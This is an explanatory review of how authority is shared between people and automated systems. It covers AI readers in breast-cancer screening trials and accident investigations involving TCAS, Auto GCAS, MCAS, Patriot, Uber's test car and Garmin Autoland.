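In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, or in some programmes if either sees something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration or consensus discussion. According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, double reading with arbitration is standard in more than 27 European countries and raises cancer detection by 6 to 15 per cent.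 An AI can replace one of the two readers without changing the rest of the procedure.

Screening programmes can also count many of the cancers they miss by tracking interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some interval cancers grew too late to be visible at screening, but if one way of reading is followed by more of them than another, it is probably missing more.

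Researchers have studied AI in four roles. As a marker, it provides decision support by pointing out suspicious areas, and radiologists make the decision. As a sorter, it decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, so it controls how much human attention the mammogram gets but not whether the woman is recalled. As an independent reader, it can send a case to arbitration on its own, though the radiologists there can overrule it. As the only first reader, it closes the cases it classifies as normal without any human looking at them.

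### MASAI: sorting and marking

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial at four sites in Sweden, used an AI as both sorter and marker. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women screened in 2021 and 2022. Half of them had standard double reading. For the other half, the AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. A radiologist reading alone could still refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, so the AI could not prevent a second human opinion.

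Radiologists found 338 cancers with the AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000), an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51). They recalled 2.1 per cent of women with the AI and 1.9 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with the AI and 765 without it. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with the AI, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

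According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women found a smaller gain, with 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it. Together, these figures and the full trial's imply that among the remaining women, detection rose to about 7.2 per 1,000 with the AI and fell to about 4.5 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got better at using the AI, but that can't explain the fall in the comparison group, so chance probably contributed to the larger gain.

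*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The researchers aimed to show that the AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. They narrowly succeeded, as the confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase. The trial gives good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but it does not show that the AI reduced them.

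Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of fewer misses than it may seem. With 338 cancers found at screening and interval cancers unchanged at 93, sensitivity would have been about 78 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the extra detections.

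Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Doctors might otherwise have found many of the other 65 at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI did not increase detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not invaded surrounding tissue. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. Results from the next screening round would help show how many of the extra detections were useful.

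MASAI also can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of marking. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start and were supposed to switch on the AI's marks only after reading the image themselves. The researchers wanted the score to influence radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

The AI labelled about 1.2 per cent of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. Their decisions kept recalls down, but how many of the dismissed warnings were correct depends on which of the women they did not recall later developed cancer.

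### ScreenTrustCAD: an AI that can call for a discussion

ScreenTrustCAD tested an AI as an independent reader at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. The trial covered 55,581 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, each read every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case, with access to the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman.

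Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. They could see which cases each combination would have sent to the discussion and what happened to those cases.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
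| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased detection by 4 per cent (confidence interval 0 to 9 per cent). The change also led to 21 per cent more women being flagged, but radiologists dismissed enough of the flagged cases in discussion that recalls fell by 4 per cent. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took two radiologists five times as long as a reading, about 84 per cent of the saving would remain.

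Two radiologists plus the AI found the most cancers but also created the most work. A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested the same arrangement with Transpara, and ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The detection rate was 0.75 per cent with the AI and 0.68 per cent without it, and discussions and recalls were also more frequent with the AI.

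As sole first reader, the AI found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half as many recalls. No human would have looked at 94 per cent of the mammograms. Radiologists would still have decided every recall, so "AI alone" describes only the first stage. The recall figure may be too low for a real service. In the trial, the radiologists in the discussion knew when two colleagues had passed an image, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the AI's warning. Radiologists in a service without human first readers would not have that information.

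ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers between the four arrangements, because every woman had the benefit of all three readings, but its figures suggest that radiologists and the AI miss many of the same cancers. The radiologists flagged 227 (92 per cent) of the 246 cancers that the AI found. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would also have flagged about 92 per cent of the cancers the AI missed. They flagged 23 of those, so the AI would have missed about 25 in total, and all three readers would have missed only about two. At MASAI's rates, however, a group of this size would have around 90 interval cancers. Some of those would have been invisible at screening, but a second reader of any kind can't be expected to catch most of what the first one misses.

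### When only the AI wants a recall

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later examined how radiologists in the discussion treated flags from different readers. Their analysis covers 54,991 of the women. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of women flagged, including those the radiologists didn't recall.

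| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 97 |
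| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

Radiologists overturned more than 95 per cent of the flags that came only from the AI. They were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist, although those recalls were much less likely to reveal cancer. After discussion, they recalled 57 per cent of the women flagged by two radiologists, and 2.5 per cent of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 39 per cent of the women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, and 25 per cent of those recalled had cancer. Dembrower says on the website of Capio St Göran's Hospital that radiologists tend to agree with each other and see the same things.

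These figures suggest, but do not prove, that the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight, as radiologists also did in laboratory experiments. If 1,800 of the AI's lone flags were on harmless features that any radiologist would recognise, and the other 86 looked worrying, the radiologists would be right to dismiss the 1,800, and a high proportion of the 86 would be cancers. Cases flagged by only one radiologist might mostly be borderline, so more of them would be recalled and a smaller share of those recalled would be cancers. The radiologists could therefore have applied the same standard of evidence to both kinds of flag and still produced these results.

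The important question is how many of the 1,800 dismissed women had cancer. If 1 per cent did, the discussion missed 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 it found from the AI's lone flags. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow up interval cancers in these women. Research on past mammograms gives some reason for concern. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that, in Norwegian data, an AI gave its highest score to about 45 per cent of mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. But radiologists had passed those images without the AI's help, and might have recalled some of the women if they had seen its warnings.

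The human veto was still necessary. Recalling every case flagged only by the AI would have added 1,886 recalls, more than the two radiologists produced in the whole trial. With the veto, each additional cancer found required about 99 discussions and between four and five recalls. An AI vote that humans can overturn is therefore practical if discussions take little time and effort, but its benefit depends on people recognising the few correct warnings among many false ones. One way to test for bias would be to withhold from the people discussing each case whether a radiologist or the AI had flagged it.

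The AI's reading was also useful when it flagged nothing. The discussion led to the recall of 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, and 18 of them had cancer. The other 605 had further tests because of a false alarm. Under ScreenTrustCAD's rules, the AI could not prevent these recalls, because any reader could send a case to discussion and no reader could block it. Letting the AI block cases would have spared the 605 women these tests but missed the 18 cancers.

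### PRAIM: radiologists choose when to use the AI

PRAIM, the largest of the three studies, took place within Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram and could individually choose whether to use software containing the AI for that examination. The study counted an examination in the AI group if at least one radiologist used the software.

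The software labelled the least suspicious images as normal and acted as a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious images to be normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. The software had no authority over recall, and it showed its marks only after the radiologist had made a judgement.

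Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, a little under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. The second radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway, so 204 is better read as a maximum.

The overall comparison depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, and recalled 44.5 and 38.4 women per 1,000. After adjustment, detection was 6.7 in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6 per cent. Adjusted recall was slightly lower in the AI group, at 37.4 compared with 38.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

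Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust their results because some radiologists used the AI software to read images it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis plan to give most weight to readers and types of image for which either software was a realistic choice. Several further checks gave similar results. This seems sensible, but it can only correct for differences the researchers knew about, so MASAI is better evidence that the AI caused the gain.

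About 60% of the additional cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. The study had not yet measured interval cancers.

### AI without a first human reader

PRAIM also estimates what would happen if the AI closed normal cases by itself. In the AI group, the software labelled 59 per cent of women's mammograms normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Closing the cases automatically would have missed those 20 cancers and avoided the other 1,885 recalls, about 94 false alarms for each cancer missed. In the adjusted analysis, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15 per cent lower, and radiologists would have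 had 57 per cent less to read.

No mammogram was actually closed this way, and the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as they did in the study. Cancers would be about two and a half times as common among those images, which could make radiologists more alert or more willing to recall patients. The calculation also counts only the cancers that radiologists caught among images the AI labelled normal. A cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed would appear only in later records.

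Radiologists may already read these images quickly. They spent a median of 16 seconds on images labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. The images labelled normal were probably easier, so the label may not have caused all of the difference.

Other comparisons give mixed results for AI working alone. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that in a study of past images, an AI's all-clear results were about as reliable as radiologists', but it would have recalled significantly more women and raised more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI identified 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, but raised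 slightly more false alarms. Both detection rates are much lower than MASAI's because they include cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, detection rose by 17.7 per cent and reading time fell by 32 per cent.

The same project then ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags a case. A wrong threshold would matter in any role, but if the AI closes cases alone, no human reader is there to notice that it is clearing too many.

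A newer version of an AI may also add less than its test results suggest. In the Norwegian study, which compared two versions of the same product, the newer one gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5 per cent, against 45.0 for the older version). The update made the AI a better substitute for a radiologist but did not help it find cancers that radiologists miss.

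### A service that has replaced a reader

Capio Sankt Göran adopted the AI after its own trial. Karolinska Institutet (2023), the medical university whose researchers helped run ScreenTrustCAD, says one radiologist supported by AI has assessed the hospital's screening mammograms since June 2023. According to AuntMinnie's conference report *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, the service then flagged more mammograms, recalled fewer women and detected more cancers than it had with two radiologists, the same pattern as in the trial.

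The change also eased a staffing problem. The journalist Mark Nicholls reports Dembrower as saying that radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear waiting lists. In a statement carried by Imaging Technology News (2024), Lunit's chief executive claimed that reading time fell by 36 per cent. These results compare one period with another, so changes in staff, equipment or the women attending could explain part of the difference. The reports also do not cover interval cancers.

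Replacing readers also reduces the number of people available when the AI fails. In MASAI, software failures left 342 mammograms without an AI score, and radiologists gave them standard double reading. This extra reading was easy to absorb while the hospitals were still double-reading half of all mammograms. A service that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would have more trouble with an outage of several weeks.

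### What carries over to other sectors

Other sectors could copy the arrangement in which an AI can raise a concern but can't act on it. They could also copy ScreenTrustCAD's method, in which the AI assessed every case in parallel and the trial recorded who raised each concern and checked what happened afterwards. An organisation that does this should follow up the warnings people dismissed as well as those they accepted. Otherwise it can't tell whether people dismissed warnings for good reason or out of habit.

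The results apply less well to decisions that must be made quickly. A consensus discussion can wait until two radiologists are free, and a recalled woman has more imaging, and a biopsy if necessary, before anyone treats her. A pilot close to V1 has no time for a discussion. A grid dispatcher with 12 minutes to decide could discuss one AI warning, but not 99 warnings for each real problem.

Judgements are also easier to keep independent in screening. A mammogram doesn't change, so two readers can assess it separately without affecting each other. In a control room, the first party to act changes the situation the other is judging. A decision about one woman's mammogram also doesn't affect the decision about the next woman's, whereas switching actions in neighbouring parts of a grid can affect each other.

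Finally, screening programmes learn about many of their errors from later diagnoses, feedback that grid operators often lack. Even with good records, MASAI needed more than 100,000 women, and about 175 interval cancers across the two groups, to rule out a 20 per cent increase in such cancers. Serious rail and aviation accidents are far too rare for such a trial, so the evidence on machines that act in those sectors comes mostly from service records and accident investigations.

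## Machines that act on their own: service records and accident reports

Investigators have reconstructed, almost second by second, several accidents involving machines that act on their own. Their reports show how people and machines divided authority and how much time and information each had. The systems below are a collision alarm, three kinds of flight software, a missile battery and a self-driving test car. The car relied partly on machine learning to recognise objects. The others follow fixed rules, so their records are relevant to AI mainly where the difficulty lay in sharing control.

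### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and predicts how close they will come. At that height, TCAS gives a warning 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and a command 35 seconds before. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself, so the pilots have to carry out the command.

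*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, describes the collision between a Tupolev and a Boeing. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, ordered the Tupolev to descend. As his message ended almost eight seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out the climb command, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft descended at almost the same rate until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

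Either the controller's order or the TCAS instruction would probably have prevented the collision on its own. BFU concludes that the controller's order, though late, would still have worked if TCAS had not reacted. A TCAS instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, so two crews who obeyed for 30 seconds, one climbing and one descending, would end up roughly 1,500 feet apart.

TCAS had no automatic link to the ground, so the controller did not know that it had issued any commands. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after the command, but other transmissions overlapped with the message and he missed it. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. Once he saw the Tupolev start to descend,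 he turned back to another flight.

The rules did not settle which instruction the Tupolev's crew should follow. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement in a traffic conflict. In the Tupolev's manual, the controller's instructions were one of the most important protections against collision, and TCAS was an additional aid. The Boeing operator's manual prohibited crews from ever manoeuvring against a TCAS command. BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but added that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

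Soon after the accident, the British aviation regulator reminded airlines that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller, and said that all advisory material already agreed on this (UK CAA, 2002). BFU agreed that some of the guidance was clear, but found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. In October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS. A later ICAO conference paper contains wording to that effect, with exceptions for commands that would endanger the aircraft and for more urgent warnings, such as an approaching stall or nearby ground. Britain's current rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also requires pilots to follow the command even when a controller has told them otherwise.

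Pilots have not consistently obeyed TCAS commands, although the rule is clear. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There* reports that, during nine million flight hours over Europe, pilots followed 38 per cent of the commands and either did not follow or flew opposite to 58 per cent. The figures were markedly better 12 seconds after the command, but even then pilots had flown almost a third of the commands incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers from IFATCA, the controllers' international federation, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent.

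These figures don't measure how often incorrect responses caused danger. FlightGlobal notes that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, did not consider it well suited to showing whether such responses made flying less safe. An incorrect response may be harmless if the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, but it is still a poor result for a system that depends on both crews following its instructions.

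One remedy is to have the machine carry out its command automatically. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 jets to do this, partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or wrongly. Automatic execution makes a correct response more likely, but the controller still needs to know about it. BFU had also recommended sending TCAS commands to controllers automatically.

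### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control when it calculates that the aircraft is about to crash into the ground. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The US Air Force began fitting it in autumn 2014.

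The division of authority changes with the time left. The pilot flies until almost the last moment, then the system acts without approval, though the pilot can override the recovery. Inagaki's take-off model uses the same logic, giving the computer authority when the pilot has too little time. One design rule listed by Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that interrupted them whenever they came near the ground would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger, and they would have good reason to turn it off.

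Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes one rescue in detail. An instructor saw a student diving and called for him to recover at 12,320 feet, then again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. The student was unable to respond. During the third call, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out. If the dive was still at 55 degrees, as it had been at the second call, the jet was losing about 900 feet every second and would have hit the ground in less than ten seconds, even if the ground was at sea level.

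The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the system's developer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The counts may differ because the two pages were last updated at different times. Popular Science describes two cases in 2020 in which pilots had passed out. Those are the most convincing saves, because nobody on board could have recovered the aircraft. It is harder to know whether a conscious pilot would have pulled up in time.

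The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, so if that is right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the claim is about capability, and a count of rescues doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent or the times it intervened when nobody was in danger.

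### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had an automatic system that moved the aircraft without the pilots' approval. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) followed a fixed rule that tilted the nose down if a sensor indicated a dangerously high angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a new Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

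The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, found that MCAS took its data from one faulty sensor. In principle the crew could counter MCAS's movements, but Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed. The Independent quotes the report's conclusion that the lack of information in manuals and training made it hard for the crew to diagnose the problem and choose the right procedure.

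AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing, following US guidance, designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had also not examined what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly on false data. A pilot may easily handle one unexpected movement but struggle when it keeps recurring and there are other warnings to deal with.

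The same aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight and landed, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. But the crew reported the defect incompletely, and engineers did not fix it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that investigators listed nine contributing factors, each of which made the accident more likely or more severe. The design of MCAS was therefore only part of the explanation, but it matters most for dividing authority.

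In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, after MCAS again acted on a false reading, and regulators grounded the model worldwide. Boeing then made MCAS less likely to act wrongly by having it compare two sensors and act only once each time the measured angle becomes too high. Regulators also required pilots to train for MCAS faults before the aircraft returned to service, which made crews more likely to recognise when the system was acting wrongly.

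### Patriot: too little time and information to object

*Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report from the US defence think tank CNAS, describes two operating modes of the Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the crew's decisions to fire. In automatic mode, the computer can fire with little direct human oversight, and the crew has to object in time if it has chosen the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen in total.

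The Tornado accident is the best documented. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was operating without its normal links to other units because its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. The computer classified the returning jet as an Iraqi missile aimed at the battery's radar. The newly trained crew, believing they were acting in self-defence, destroyed the jet from 25 kilometres away. At an assumed speed of 1,000 metres a second, a missile would have covered that distance in 25 seconds, so if the computer had been right, waiting for better information could have killed the crew.

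FlightGlobal describes the operators as destroying the Tornado, so they may have approved the launch rather than failed to veto an automatic one. The difference was small in practice, because the crew had formal authority to refuse but needed independent evidence to do so sensibly. They lacked the communications to get that evidence and had little time.

Friendly fire made up a large share of the Patriot's combat record. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. With the two friendly aircraft, that makes 11 targets, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18 per cent of engagements, a rate of friendly fire it calls unacceptable. A Patriot also tracked a third allied aircraft by mistake, and the aircraft's pilot bombed the Patriot's radar.

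Commanders then barred crews from using fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable identification signal, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The signal deals with the Tornado problem more directly, because requiring a person to fire helps only if that person can tell that the computer is wrong. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board, which advised the US defence secretary, as finding that the problem was "not exactly a surprise". The Board could not understand why the military had never fixed it properly.

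### Passive supervision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and correct the system's mistakes. She could take over at any time by steering, braking or pressing a button. The computer was in control at the time of the crash. The operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes by then, according to the US safety investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

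Smart Cities Dive reports that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross, because it was not programmed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever Uber's own computer was driving. Safety therefore depended on the operator noticing a danger that the software had failed to predict.

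She was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Whatever her own responsibility, this weakness in the arrangement was predictable. The experiments on partly automated driving found that drivers look away from the road more when a car steers and controls its speed. A second person could have watched both the road and the operator.

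The software's changing classifications could also have been useful. If the car had slowed or alerted the operator whenever it could not identify an object in its path, she might have had several seconds to respond. But a car that brakes for every doubtful object would stop often and might cause other collisions. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of how the car would handle a different accident, because it is the company's own account of how new software would have handled one it already knew about.

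The investigators also recommended that the US road safety regulator require companies testing such cars, not only Uber, to submit safety self-assessments. NHTSA (2020) addressed this proposal in its reply.

### An automatic landing in 2025

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet on a flight from Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland then took control automatically. The system follows programmed procedures to choose an airport, fly there and land. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* says that the two pilots were conscious and, after some initial confusion, chose to leave the system on and monitor it because flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reports Garmin's statement that this was the system's first use in an emergency.

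The pilots had a veto and enough time to use it. They could watch what the system was doing for the rest of the flight and take over if it did something wrong. It also made sense for the system to act without being asked, because a pilot without oxygen at 23,000 feet can become too confused to fly within minutes.

People outside the cockpit had less accurate information. Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, an automated summary of press reports, says that Autoland's radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation". Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports the operator's later statement that both pilots had been capable throughout. The pilots had lost contact with air traffic control, so they could not easily correct the message. The error did no apparent harm, but a controller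 who believes the pilots are incapacitated will not expect them to take over and change course.

US authorities were still reviewing the event in late December. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing, but weaker evidence that it prevented an accident, because the pilots might have landed safely themselves.

### What counts as an automation failure?

Several of these machines worked as designed. The BFU found no sign of a TCAS malfunction at Überlingen, and MCAS lowered the nose because its only sensor showed a dangerous angle. Whether these events count as automation failures affects which experiments are relevant to them.

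Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers often define "automation failure" too narrowly or too broadly, and that either mistake makes models of human performance less useful. They review three aviation events that a narrow definition leaves out. The paper continues their dispute with Wickens and colleagues, who did not count a broken valve in a nuclear simulator as an automation failure.

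In most experiments on return-to-manual performance, the aid stops and the person has to do the task alone. None of the accidents above happened that way, which supports Skraaning and Jamieson on this point. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, Patriot identified friendly aircraft as missiles, and Uber's car kept driving. People had to notice that a working machine was doing the wrong thing, and sometimes had to struggle to regain control. An operator who copes well when an aid stops may cope badly when it keeps running but makes errors.

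A very broad definition would be no better. If every accident involving a machine counted as an automation failure, the term would cover a failed sensor, a confusing manual and a sleeping supervisor, and nobody could predict how people would respond to all three. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses how the idea becomes harder to apply as the boundaries of the system expand. At Überlingen, the "system" could mean TCAS, which did not fail; the two cockpits; or the whole air traffic service, which did fail and had let one controller work alone at night.

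Skraaning and Jamieson sort failures by how they come about, and their article drew 15 commentaries. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) puts more weight on how well displays show what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed, which fits MCAS well. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues propose a complementary classification based on whether people are relying on practised skills, known rules or reasoning from knowledge. This matters in practice because a pilot who knows the rule for a TCAS conflict can act at once, while one who has to reason it out may need more than 35 seconds.

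Another objection is that the scheme pays too little attention to the barriers that stop a failure from becoming an accident. There were several such barriers at Überlingen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their radar and tried 11 times to phone Zurich, but the phone system was down for maintenance. Knowing the type of cockpit failure would not have revealed that weakness.

### Conditions for letting a machine act

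Five conditions help separate the successes from the failures. The machine has a narrow task, it acts late enough to leave ordinary decisions to people, people can see what it is doing, they can override it in time, and everyone knows whose instruction prevails. The table shows whether each system met these conditions at the time of the event. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| System | Narrow task | Acts only when needed | Visible state | Usable override | Settled rule for conflicts |
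|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autoland, 2025 | Yes | Mostly | To the pilots, but not to controllers | Yes | Yes |
| TCAS, 2002 | Yes | Yes | To the pilots, but not to the controller | Yes, since pilots flew the aircraft | No |
| MCAS, 2018 | Yes | No | No | Only for crews who recognised the problem | No |
| Patriot, 2003 | Partly | No | Partly | Rarely in time | Partly |
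| Uber test car, 2018 | No | No | Partly | Only if the operator was watching | Yes |

No single condition is enough. MCAS had as narrow a task as Auto GCAS, and the Uber operator could take control with one press of the brake. TCAS met most of the conditions in 2002, but pilots still needed a rule for what to do when a controller contradicted it.

Acting late helps only when the machine can finish the job by itself. Auto GCAS can wait because it needs no human help once it starts. If a machine waits as long but relies on a person to correct it, the person will almost certainly fail. Uber's system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when even an attentive operator could have done little.

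The successful systems also had an easier problem because they had a safe action available. The ground does not move, and pulling up is almost always safe when a crash is seconds away. Landing on a suitable runway is a good outcome whether or not the pilots are well. Patriot had no such safe action, because firing could kill an ally and holding fire could kill the crew. An overloaded power line is more like the Patriot case because both switching and waiting can cause a blackout. A grid operator could meet all five conditions and still have a machine whose actions cause harm.

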